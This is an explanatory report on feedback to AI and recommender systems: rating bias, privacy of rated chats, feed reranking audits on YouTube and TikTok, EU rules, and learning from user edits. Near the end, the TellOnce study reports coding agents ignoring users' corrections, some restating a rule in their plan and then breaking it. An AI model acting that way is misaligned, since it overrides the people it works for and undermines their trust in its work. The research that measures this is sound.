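| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that users rate | 2% | 0.5% | 0.575% |
| Ratings | 1,000 down | 4,750 up | 5,750 |

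Of the 5,750 ratings, 1,000 (17%) are negative. That is more than three times the true share of bad answers, even though every rating is correct. The overall response rate in this example is close to Cider Chat's.

The distortion follows a simple rule:

apparent odds of a bad answer = true odds × (share of bad answers rated / share of good answers rated)

Here the true odds of a bad answer are 5 to 95. Users are four times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, so the apparent odds are 20 to 95, and 17% of answers appear bad. If users were four times as likely to rate a good answer instead, only 1.3% would appear bad.

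Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the estimate. With 5,750 ratings, the usual 95% margin of error is about one percentage point, so the developer would conclude that between 16% and 18% of answers are bad. Ten million answers would produce a narrower range around the same wrong number. *Who's in Charge?* estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating a result on many random resamples of the data. This shows how much the result could vary by chance, but it doesn't account for the conversations that nobody rated.

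Ratings can still reveal a trend if people's rating habits stay the same, because the distortion then stays constant. A redesign can change those habits. Suppose a new model reduces the share of bad answers from 5% to 4%, but the developer also makes the thumbs-up button less prominent, so that users rate only 0.25% of good answers. A million answers now produce 800 negative ratings and 2,400 positive ones. The apparent share of bad answers rises from 17% to 25%, although the actual share has fallen.

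A developer can get a better estimate by choosing answers at random and having trained reviewers judge them. If 5% of 2,000 random answers are bad, the margin of error is also about one percentage point, but the estimate centres on the true figure. Volunteered ratings are still useful for finding problems. The 1,000 thumbs-downs in the example identify 1,000 bad answers, while the random sample would contain only about 100.

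The example also assumes that users recognise every bad answer. Suppose instead that users miss the errors in half of the bad answers and treat those answers like good ones. The ratings then consist of 500 thumbs-downs and 4,875 thumbs-ups, and the apparent share of bad answers falls to 9%. This is closer to the truth only because two mistakes partly cancel out. The thumbs-ups now include 125 for bad answers, which would be a problem for a developer training a model to earn more thumbs-ups.

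### Rating the same thing twice

A person may not rate the same thing consistently. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had people rate the same films more than once on a five-star scale. The root-mean-square difference between a person's ratings, an average that gives extra weight to large gaps, ranged from about 0.56 to 0.82 stars. A recommender that predicts someone's rating to within half a star therefore matches that person's ratings about as closely as their own repeat ratings do.

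Such evidence is harder to collect for chatbots. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that a user who enters the same prompt again will probably get a different answer, so a change in the rating may reflect a change in the answer. ChatGPT users also couldn't change a rating after submitting it. Frik and colleagues found the same restriction in many products, and one of their participants wanted a way to take back something sent "in the heat of the moment".

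When most ratings are positive, inconsistent rating inflates the share of thumbs-downs. Suppose that in the example above, each user has a 10% chance of pressing the thumb that doesn't match their considered opinion. Two ratings of the same answer by the same person would then agree 82% of the time. Of the 1,000 ratings of bad answers, 100 would become positive, and of the 4,750 ratings of good answers, 475 would become negative. Total thumbs-downs would rise from 1,000 to 1,375, and the apparent share of bad answers from 17% to 24%. More than a third of the thumbs-downs would be on answers the user considered good.

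### What a rating sends to the company

To learn from a thumbs-down, a developer needs to see the answer and the request that led to it. The companies behind the leading assistants therefore collect the surrounding conversation, and sometimes other data, along with the rating.

| Product | What the company may use with a rating | How long it keeps it | Possible training use after opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
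| ChatGPT, personal accounts | The entire conversation | No separate period stated for ratings | Yes |
| Claude, personal accounts | The entire conversation | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Gemini, with "Keep activity" off | The last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps | Up to 3 years | Yes |

The last column matters most to people who have told a company not to train on their conversations, because sending feedback is an exception to that choice in each of these products. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists material people provide through the thumbs as a separate reason for training, apart from the user's general permission. This exception became relevant to more people in September 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic then began training on conversations unless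 users turned the setting off. Previously, they had to turn it on.

The difference in how rated and unrated chats are handled is largest for Gemini. With "Keep activity" off, Google normally keeps chats with the user's account for 72 hours and doesn't use them to improve its models. Submitting feedback changes both, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (updated October 2026). Specially trained teams review the feedback together with chats from the previous 24 hours, including any unrelated ones, and Google keeps the reviewed material for up to three years after disconnecting it from the account.

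Anthropic collects less surrounding material. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copied it into the chat. Both companies separate the feedback from the user's identity, but this doesn't remove names or medical details that the user typed into the conversation.

OpenAI is less specific about how long it keeps rated chats. According to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI schedules a chat for permanent deletion within 30 days after the user deletes it. It makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* links the last exception to content that users have allowed it to use to improve its models. Deleting a rated chat may therefore not remove a copy that OpenAI has already de-identified for training.

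Microsoft has published less about individual ratings. *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) explained that the company's models can learn from aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections in Copilot, and that consumers would be able to opt out of training. The statement is from August 2024 and may not describe current practice.

Employers face a similar problem, because one employee's rating could send a confidential conversation to the supplier. Anthropic lets the owners of Team and Enterprise accounts turn off ratings for everyone in the organisation. OpenAI says that pressing thumbs-down in its Playground, where developers try out its models, gives users the option to share the conversation up to that point, including files. This at least lets them complain without sharing the conversation.

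People don't always expect to share this much. Many of the eBay users assumed that a thumbs-down would send the company the AI's output and the exchange that led to it. Only two of the 13 mentioned that the company might also receive other data, such as their location or purchase history. Most were not very concerned about being identifiable, and some wanted the company to be able to contact them. But they were discussing shopping, and people may feel differently about sharing a conversation about their health or job.

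If people avoid rating sensitive conversations, those conversations will be underrepresented in the data, however good or bad the answers were. Clear notices would let users make that choice knowingly, even if some then decided not to rate. Yet Frik and colleagues found that products usually displayed privacy information only after the user had pressed a thumb button, and in some cases the product had already sent the vote.

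## Reranking: changing the order of results and feeds

A search engine or social media feed has far more items than anyone can look at, so their order largely determines what people see. Reranking means changing that order, either directly or by stating preferences. An item that falls from third place to three-hundredth is almost as hard to find as a deleted one. Users can't type in the right order for a feed the way they can type in the right name for a face, so most controls accept simpler feedback, such as an objection to one video, and the system infers the rest.

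### How a list gets its order

A simple recommender describes users and items by topic. Suppose a news app stores a profile of 0.6 for sport and 0.5 for news for one reader, and also records how much each article concerns each topic. It scores an article like this:

score = (sport in profile × sport in article) + (news in profile × news in article)

An article purely about sport has 1 for sport and 0 for news, so it scores 0.6. An article purely about news scores 0.5 and appears below it. An article about a football club's finances, with 0.6 for sport and 0.8 for news, scores 0.36 + 0.40 = 0.76 and appears above both.

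Large services use many more numbers. A model learns most of them from users' behaviour, and they have no names like "sport". The services also combine many kinds of evidence. A YouTube vice-president quoted by Deccan Herald listed clicks, watch time, survey responses, sharing, likes and dislikes.

Users can change the order by changing the profile, the scoring or the set of items that may appear.

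| Control | What it changes | What happens to sport articles |
|---|---|---|
| Marking an item wanted or unwanted | The profile, by inference | All of them move up or down |
| Choosing topics from a list | The profile, directly | All of them move up or down |
| Hiding a source or a word | Which items may appear | Matching articles disappear and the rest stay put |
| Moving a slider | How much one property counts in the score | Those with more of that property move most |
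| Writing a request | Any of these, once a model has interpreted it | It depends on the interpretation |
| Switching to a chronological feed | The whole scoring method | The newest comes first |

### Rocchio's relevance feedback

Search researchers worked on this problem long before social media feeds existed. In relevance feedback, a searcher marks some results as relevant or irrelevant, and the system searches again with a revised query. J. J. Rocchio's formula, published in 1971, is the classic way to revise the query, and it works equally well on a profile:

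new profile = α × old profile + β × average of wanted items − γ × average of unwanted items

The developer chooses the weights α, β and γ. Textbooks often suggest 1 for α, 0.75 for β and 0.15 for γ. A wanted item then counts five times as much as an unwanted one, because it shows what to look for, while an unwanted item only rules something out.

Suppose the reader rejects one sport article and marks nothing as wanted. The profile becomes:

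sport = 0.6 − (0.15 × 1) = 0.45

news = 0.5 − (0.15 × 0) = 0.50

News now ranks first, but a sport article still scores 0.45, so the app has demoted sport without removing it. On a day with only three news articles, the fourth item in the feed could be about sport. A reader who wanted no more sport would probably think the button was broken, even though it worked as the developer intended.

| What the reader does | Sport | News | Ranks first |
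|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.50 | Sport |
| Rejects one sport article | 0.45 | 0.50 | News |
| Rejects one sport article, then reads another to the end | 1.20 | 0.50 | Sport |
| Rejects only the article about the club's finances | 0.51 | 0.38 | Sport |

The third row applies if the app treats reading to the end as a sign that the reader wanted the article. One such article adds 0.75, enough to cancel five rejections. In the last row, the reader may have been tired of football, but the article was mostly about news, so the app lowers news more than sport.

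The formula also averages the unwanted items, so rejecting four sport articles before the app updates the profile lowers sport by 0.15, the same as rejecting one. If the app updates after every rejection, four rejections reduce sport to zero.

### Filters, sliders and custom feeds

People who never want to see something again need a filter, which removes matching items regardless of their score. Meta's *User Control*, last updated in March 2026, lists both filters and feedback for the recommender among the controls on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Marking a post "Not interested" gives the recommender one more piece of evidence. Adding "meat" to the Hidden Words list hides suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain the word. Users can also snooze suggested posts for 30 days or switch to a chronological feed of the accounts they follow.

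Filters are more predictable than profile changes, but they also remove things the user would have wanted. A vegetarian who hides "meat" may lose recipes for meat substitutes. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 social media users and asked them to think aloud as they adjusted the controls on a simulated feed. The controls were a word filter, an on-off switch for toxic posts and two kinds of slider. Many users resisted strict settings because they feared missing relevant posts or wanted to hear other people out, even if their posts might be offensive.

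A slider avoids the all-or-nothing choice. For example, a feed could subtract a penalty for toxicity from each post's score:

final score = topic score − (slider setting × toxicity)

Suppose one post has a topic score of 0.60 and a toxicity of 0.5, and another has 0.45 and 0.1. With the slider at 0, the more toxic post ranks first. At 0.5, the more toxic post's score falls to 0.35 and the other's to 0.40, so they swap places. But the user sees only the slider and can't tell what its middle setting means. Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees wanted clearer definitions, and the researchers recommend showing example posts for each setting.

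On Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers create feeds, users can go further and build their own ranking. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let them base it on topics, keywords, emotional signals and authors. *PILOT* (2025) describes two studies of another feed-building system on Bluesky. Participants switched between controls, using quick reactions to steer the feed while browsing and written rules or plain-language requests when they had something specific in mind. More powerful controls did not always take more effort. Effort depended partly on whether participants could tell what the system had recorded.

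### Clicks and position bias

People rerank feeds even if they never open a settings page, because recommenders treat clicks as implicit feedback. If readers click an article often, the system moves it up for them and perhaps for others. But people can click only what they see, and they see the top of a list more often than the bottom. As a result, an item gets more clicks because of its place in the list, a form of selection bias called position bias.

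The usual correction divides the clicks by the share of people who see that place:

corrected clicks = clicks / share of people who see the place

| | Article A, at the top | Article B, further down |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 10 | 6 |
| Share of people who see the place | 100% | 40% |
| Corrected clicks | 10 | 15 |

Suppose 100 people open a list of articles. All of them see article A at the top, and 10 click it (10%). Only 40 see article B, which is lower down, and 6 of them click it (15%). Correcting for how many people see each article moves B to the top, because a larger share of the people who see it click it. Without the correction, A would stay at the top and keep collecting more clicks, which would seem to justify its position.

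The developer has to estimate how much less attention an article gets in a lower position. One way is to show a small share of visitors the same articles in randomly chosen positions. If an article gets 100 clicks at the top and 40 further down, from equal numbers of visitors, the lower position gets about 40% as much attention. Visitors in the test sometimes get a worse order, so companies have a reason to keep the test small.

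Dividing by a small share also magnifies the effect of accidental clicks. In a position that 2% of people see, a single mistaken click counts as 50 clicks. Developers often cap the correction to prevent this, but the cap leaves some of the bias in place. The method assumes that people who see an item click it only because it interests them. Some click the first result because they trust the search engine to put the best one there, and dividing by visibility doesn't remove that effect. The method also can't help an item that nobody has seen.

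### Mozilla's audit of YouTube

A company can measure whether its own buttons work by comparing users' feeds before and after they press them. Outsiders have to test the system without seeing the ranking formula, which researchers call an audit. One of the largest audits is *Does this button work?*, published in 2022 by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. It reports on 22,722 volunteers and about 568 million recommended videos.

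The volunteers installed a browser extension that, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, assigned each person at random to a group. In all but one group, the extension added an identical "Stop Recommending" button to videos on YouTube. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a "Dislike", a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In a control group, it sent nothing.

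Random assignment makes the comparison much stronger because the groups differed only by chance and by the signal their button sent. If people had chosen their own controls, those who picked "Don't recommend channel" might have been more annoyed than those who picked "Dislike", or have had different tastes.

Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 of the volunteers rejected 30,314 videos. Mozilla paired each rejected video with videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated similarity for the rest of the 163 million pairs that Mozilla could analyse.

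Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. These percentages come from the pairs that the assistants judged, most of which Mozilla selected to include many likely matches. In the control group as a whole, the model estimated that about 2.3% of pairs were bad. If the same reductions applied there, 1,000 recommendations would include about 20 bad ones after "Not interested" and 13 after "Don't recommend channel", compared with 23 if the button had no effect.

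One volunteer watched a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, then removed it from their watch history. For the next three months, YouTube kept recommending videos about people's medical disasters after eating strange things. Bad recommendations became less common over time in every group, including the control group, so the buttons don't explain the decline. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* suggests that YouTube's mix of popular videos may have changed, or that YouTube may lower its estimate of a person's interest in a topic if they stop watching videos about it.

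YouTube rejected the findings. Its spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, said in a statement quoted by Deccan Herald that the report didn't take into account how YouTube's systems work. She also said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. According to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, Hernandez said that viewers can block a particular video or channel.

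This is a fair objection to part of Mozilla's measure. A person who rejects one video about the war in Ukraine may still want news about the war, and Mozilla acknowledged that one rejection shouldn't necessarily suppress a whole topic. Mozilla also couldn't rule out that people later watched similar videos, which would give YouTube a reason to recommend more of them.

The objection is weaker for channels. After people in the control group rejected a video, about 0.4% of their later recommendations came from the same channel. In the "Don't recommend channel" group, the share was about 0.1%. The button cut the share by roughly three-quarters, but a button that blocks a channel should cut it to zero. Some people may have found the channel again through search and watched it, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

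Mozilla also tested whether people would give more feedback if the button were easier to use. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while the extension's button took one. People with the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people without it. A few very active users made these averages unreliable, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

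The volunteers had installed a tool for studying unwanted recommendations, so they probably disliked YouTube's suggestions more than most viewers do. This matters more for estimating how often people press the button than for measuring how YouTube responds.

### Simulated users on YouTube and TikTok

Later audits used automated accounts, which researchers can program to behave identically except for one action. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran 140 of these accounts in August 2022, and 139 finished. Each watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the political left or the political right. This raised that subject's share of the top ten homepage recommendations to between 20% and 37%. Each account then used one method to try to remove those recommendations, repeating it up to 40 times.

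"Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. That is eight times the figure in Mozilla's audit.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented, according to Mozilla | Average reduction on the homepage, according to Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for new recommendations |
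| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

A redesign of YouTube is an unlikely explanation, since the accounts ran only about two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data. The difference in persistence probably matters more. The automated accounts rejected a video on the subject whenever one appeared, for up to 40 rounds, and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers who used the button rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and continued to use YouTube normally. In the Rocchio example, five rejections counted for no more than one article read to the end. YouTube has not said that it uses this formula, but any recommender that learns from viewing has to weigh views against rejections somehow.

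Location also explains part of the gap. Liu and colleagues found that none of the methods significantly reduced unwanted recommendations in the sidebar next to a video. Mozilla counted recommendations in both locations and also found weaker effects in the sidebar. The video someone is watching gives YouTube fresh evidence of their interests, which may outweigh an old rejection.

The automated accounts also show that "Don't recommend channel" mostly blocks the rejected channel, not its subject. After it was used, at most 2% of homepage recommendations came from channels the account had rejected, but 16% to 24% came from other channels on the same subject. "Not interested" reduced both kinds of recommendation. These figures are rough because each combination of subject and method had only five accounts and 50 recommendations.

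Many viewers did not know about the most effective button. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults, of whom 274 passed the attention checks. After adjusting for age and gender, they estimated that 44% of adult YouTube users in the US were unaware of "Not interested" and 65% were unaware of "Don't recommend channel". In contrast, 94% knew about "Dislike", one of the less effective controls in both audits. People who had used the buttons to remove recommendations rated the effectiveness of "Don't recommend channel" at 4.1 out of 5 and "Not interested" at 3.4. They may have rated the channel button higher because they could check whether it had worked.

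TikTok relies heavily on viewing time, so users might expect a button to matter less there. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this with automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app. They made an account that watched videos on one topic, then copied its viewing history to new accounts by replaying the messages the app had sent to TikTok. The copies started with similar feeds, so any large difference that developed later would be due to what each account did next.

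In one experiment, the researchers copied an account that had watched cooking videos and ran each copy for 200 more videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them and 16% for copies that skipped each one within two seconds. They made up only 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested", even though these copies watched each cooking video before rejecting it. That share was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history.

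The researchers then ran five rounds each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" reduced content on the topic significantly more than skipping in 10 of the 15 rounds, and the two were about equally effective in the others. As on YouTube, the more effective control was hard to find, because users had to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

Next, some accounts stopped objecting and started watching videos on the topic again, while otherwise identical accounts continued to object. Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse if the accounts that resumed watching then received significantly more videos on the topic.

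| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A feed that returns to content the user once rejected may be working as it should. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, and most people would want the feed to respond. But a person trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment and still want the earlier rejection to count. TikTok can't tell these two people apart from their viewing alone. A filter that lasts until the user removes it would suit the second person better than a change to the profile.

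The TikTok accounts were also far more narrowly focused than real people. They followed one topic, never liked or shared anything, and objected to every video their classifier detected on that topic. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't claim that real users would see effects of the same size. Both audits show that the buttons can work when someone uses them relentlessly, but the buttons did little for Mozilla's volunteers in ordinary use.

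### Topic lists and plain-language requests

The buttons in these audits all require users to see something unwanted first. Since late 2025, Meta has introduced controls that let people state what they want in advance. The main one, Your Algorithm, shows an AI-generated summary of the topics Instagram infers a person likes and lets the person type in topics to see more or less of. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the feature launched in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026, by which time it was available worldwide in English, and to the main feed in June.

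A change in one part of the app now applies to all three. Instagram also labels some posts with the interest that led to the recommendation, such as "From Running", and users can tap the label to update their preferences. This lets them correct the profile itself. In the Rocchio example, a reader could see that the app had recorded an interest in sport and remove it, instead of rejecting sport articles one by one and hoping that this would correct the profile.

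Facebook also has a version, and *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people can edit their list of interests or tell a chatbot what they want to see more of. When someone adds an interest, Facebook gives it extra weight for a limited period. Some boost is probably necessary because a new interest has no viewing history to support it. Suppose an app scores a reader's interest in news at 0.50 and sport at 0.45, and the reader adds chess, which the app scores at 0.30. Chess would rank last. A temporary boost of 0.30 would put it first, and the reader's response to the chess articles could then determine whether it stayed there.

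Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a similar feature called Dear Algo. In its list of controls, Meta groups Dear Algo with Your Algorithm as a way for people to enter topics they want to see more or less of.

Plain-language requests let people express preferences that a topic list can't, such as "match reports, but no transfer rumours". A language model has to convert the request into settings the ranking system can use, perhaps a higher weight for one topic and a filter for another. The conversion can be wrong, and it can only use distinctions that the ranking system records. If the system stores "football" as a single topic, it can't separate reports from rumours, even if the language model interprets the request correctly.

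The company also doesn't allow some requests. The full headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) adds "unless you want to see more posts from accounts you follow". Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has acknowledged the underlying problem. He said in comments quoted by Social Media Today (2026) that following people used to be a meaningful way to shape a feed, but that it "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in June Instagram was testing new ways to reach Your Algorithm, but that the tests did not address some of users' biggest requests.

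No one appears to have published an independent measurement of how many people use Your Algorithm or Dear Algo, or of how much either changes a feed. Social Media Today's columnist predicted that people won't use Your Algorithm because they prefer convenience, but gave no figures. Usage figures alone would not show that it works, because a control that does nothing can still please people. If researchers could adapt the TikTok audit's copying method to Instagram, they could test Your Algorithm's effect by giving two accounts the same history, removing a topic from one account's list and comparing the feeds.

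The closest available evidence comes from a different system. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a live test of a feed that uses a language model to interpret feedback. It replaced fixed options such as "spam" with buttons that changed with the context, and these accounted for 76% of interactions with the system. With the full system, users gave less negative feedback, which the paper treats as a sign of a better feed. With the new buttons alone, clicks on the controls rose by 3.3%, but the quality of the feed did not improve significantly. Better buttons can therefore collect more corrections without significantly improving the feed if the company doesn't also change how the ranking uses them.

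### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria that determine what they recommend and any options users have to change those criteria. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface that shows the recommendations.

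Article 38 adds a stricter rule for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests. A feed that shows everyone the same popular posts would qualify.

A company could comply on paper while hiding the option without profiling or constantly urging people to switch back. In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* that platforms should present the options equally and should not nudge people towards the one that uses profiling. While the other option is active, the platform should also stop collecting and processing personal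 data to profile the user. A "Not interested" button could presumably still hide a post in that mode, but the platform could not use it to build a record of the person's tastes.

Neither article specifies how much a correction must change the feed. A platform that lets people change the main criteria by marking videos "Not interested" must disclose that option, but the articles set no minimum for how many similar videos it must then remove. On the largest platforms, people have a legal right to a feed that isn't based on their profile, but if they want to keep a personalised feed and correct it, they still depend on how much weight the company gives their corrections.

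Regulators can also demand changes to a particular feed. In November 2026, the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

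## Edits and replies: correcting what a model has written

Unlike a photo label, which is either right or wrong, an email draft can contain the right news, the wrong date and a greeting that is too stiff. People who need the text usually fix it themselves, ask for another version or tell the model what is wrong. Programmers do the same with code when one line of a function fails.

Developers value these corrections partly because they can expect reasonable quality from users, who edit the text for their own benefit. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, contrast such edits with the judgements of annotators hired to compare pairs of answers.

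### One draft, three corrections

Priya asks an assistant to tell her colleague Sam that the budget meeting has moved to Thursday at 3 pm. The assistant writes:

> Dear Sam, I hope you are well. The budget meeting has moved to Tuesday at 3 pm. Kind regards, Priya

She changes it to:

> Hi Sam, The budget meeting has moved to Thursday at 3 pm. Priya

She could also have asked for another try or replied with a complaint.

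| What Priya does | What the system receives | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the draft | A text she was willing to send, and every change she made | Her reasons for each change |
| Asks for another try | A hint that the draft fell short | What was wrong, or whether she only wanted to see an alternative |
| Replies "wrong day" | The location of one error | Whether she also disliked the greeting |

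The edit contains the most information, but it is still ambiguous. Priya may have cut "I hope you are well" because she dislikes the phrase, or because she had already spoken to Sam that morning.

### What one edit contains

Misra and colleagues point out that a single edit provides three kinds of training data. The edited text is an example of a good answer. The draft and the edited text form a comparison in which the user preferred the edited text. The amount of editing can be used as a reward signal, with higher rewards for drafts that need fewer changes.

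The usual measure of editing effort is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Priya replaced two words and deleted seven, so the distance in words is 9. Dividing by the 20 words of the draft gives a score of 0.45. Eight of her nine changes were to the tone and one corrected the day, but it was the wrong day that would have made Sam miss the meeting. The score measures how much work the user did, which can be very different from how serious the mistakes were.

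Whether an edit is used as an example or a comparison matters most when the edit is incomplete. If Priya is in a hurry, she may correct the day and leave the stiff greeting. If her edited email is used as an example, the model learns to write "Dear Sam, I hope you are well". With a comparison, it learns only, and correctly, that the version with Thursday is better than the one with Tuesday.

Misra and colleagues tested this with language models acting as users. A thorough editor enforced all its preferences, while a light editor enforced only some of them each time. The researchers trained a model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then measured how much a thorough editor changed its output on 200 new tasks.

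| Average edit cost on new tasks | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, light editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, light editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as examples | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training on examples from the light editor barely improved the summaries, as expected from the argument about incomplete edits, and training on comparisons worked better. But comparisons from the thorough editor made the summaries worse than no training at all. Using both worked very well for summaries but hardly helped with emails revised by the light editor. The best use of edits therefore depends on the task and on how thoroughly people edit, which a developer may not know in advance. Misra and colleagues suggest training several versions of the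 model and choosing between them using edits made after release.

### Inferring a preference from repeated edits

Training a separate model for every user would be expensive, and it could undo the safety testing that the original model went through. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed leaving the model unchanged and writing down what each user seems to want. They called this framework PRELUDE, and much of the later work on learning from edits builds on it. Their method, CIPHER, repeats the same steps for each task:

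1. It finds the most similar past tasks, up to five in the best-performing versions, and retrieves the preference it recorded for each.
2. A language model merges these into one description, which CIPHER adds to the instructions for the new draft.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is small, CIPHER keeps the description. If it is large, the language model writes a new description that would explain the changes.
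5. CIPHER stores the description with the task.

After Priya's edit, the description might be "informal, brief, no pleasantries". CIPHER would use it for her next message to a colleague, but ideally not for a letter to a client, because the letter would resemble different past tasks.

To test this, Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate a user with different preferences for five kinds of document to summarise and four kinds of email. The simulated user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia articles, for example, and questions and answers for film reviews. CIPHER received no label for the kind of document. Over 200 rounds, it reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing. Two simpler methods that inferred one preference for all documents led to more editing of summaries than the system that learned nothing, probably because they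 applied the wrong style so firmly.

CIPHER was still far from the best possible result. When the researchers gave the model the true preferences, editing fell by 86% for summaries and 94% for emails. The researchers also asked three people to edit summaries to fit an assigned preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. Because the preference was assigned, this doesn't show how well CIPHER would learn a person's own taste.

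Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, found several weaknesses in the PRELUDE test. The model's draft influences the user's final text, so an edited text partly reflects the model's own style. The simulated user also left a draft alone once it was good enough, so a draft matching 65% of the preferences could score the same as a perfect one. Some preferences, such as "clear", described what the model would have done anyway.

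In their own test, the simulated user writes each text from scratch. Their method, PROSE, drafts the same text, compares its draft with the user's, and revises its description of the user until the two match or it reaches a limit. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and drops any part that the user's earlier texts don't support. On the new test, PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER. Checking several texts addresses the ambiguity in Priya's edit, because one missing pleasantry could be an accident, but five emails without any suggest a habit.

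### Memories that users can read and change

Gao and colleagues pointed out that because CIPHER's descriptions are ordinary sentences, a product could show them to users and let users edit them. The main chat assistants now do something similar with what they remember from conversations. Claude's memory can include what Anthropic calls "communication preferences and working style". Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026) describes this memory as short files sorted by topic, which users can read, edit or delete. A correction to one file applies to every later conversation. If Claude had recorded that Priya likes informal emails, she could change this to "informal with colleagues, formal with clients".

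ChatGPT shows a summary of what it remembers, and users can type a correction or highlight the part that is wrong. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT can use. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the information less likely to come up but does not delete its source, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also train on remembered information if the user allows training, so a correction to one person's profile can affect the shared model.

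A system can remember a preference and still fail to act on it. Following stated preferences is one of OpenAI's three aims for memory. The Decoder reported that, in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3% with the version introduced in 2026.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in coding agents, which write and run code on a user's behalf. From 32 long transcripts of real work, they collected cases where an agent went against a user's correction, such as an instruction to delete temporary files before finishing. They turned these cases into 19 new tasks with 29 preferences to check, and tested six models on these tasks.

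| What the agent had | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user's preferences | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with automatic checks | 70.1% |

Checking the agent's work against the relevant rules made a difference, but picking out those rules made almost none. Some agents had repeated a rule in their plan and then broken it. In response, the researchers built TellOnce, a system that decides whether a correction should outlast the current task and whether it applies to one project or all of them. It then writes a rule and, where possible, a test that can block an action or send the work back for revision. In later trials with simulated users, agents without memory broke nearly every preference on one set of tasks,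 while agents with TellOnce broke between 35% and 69%, depending on the model.

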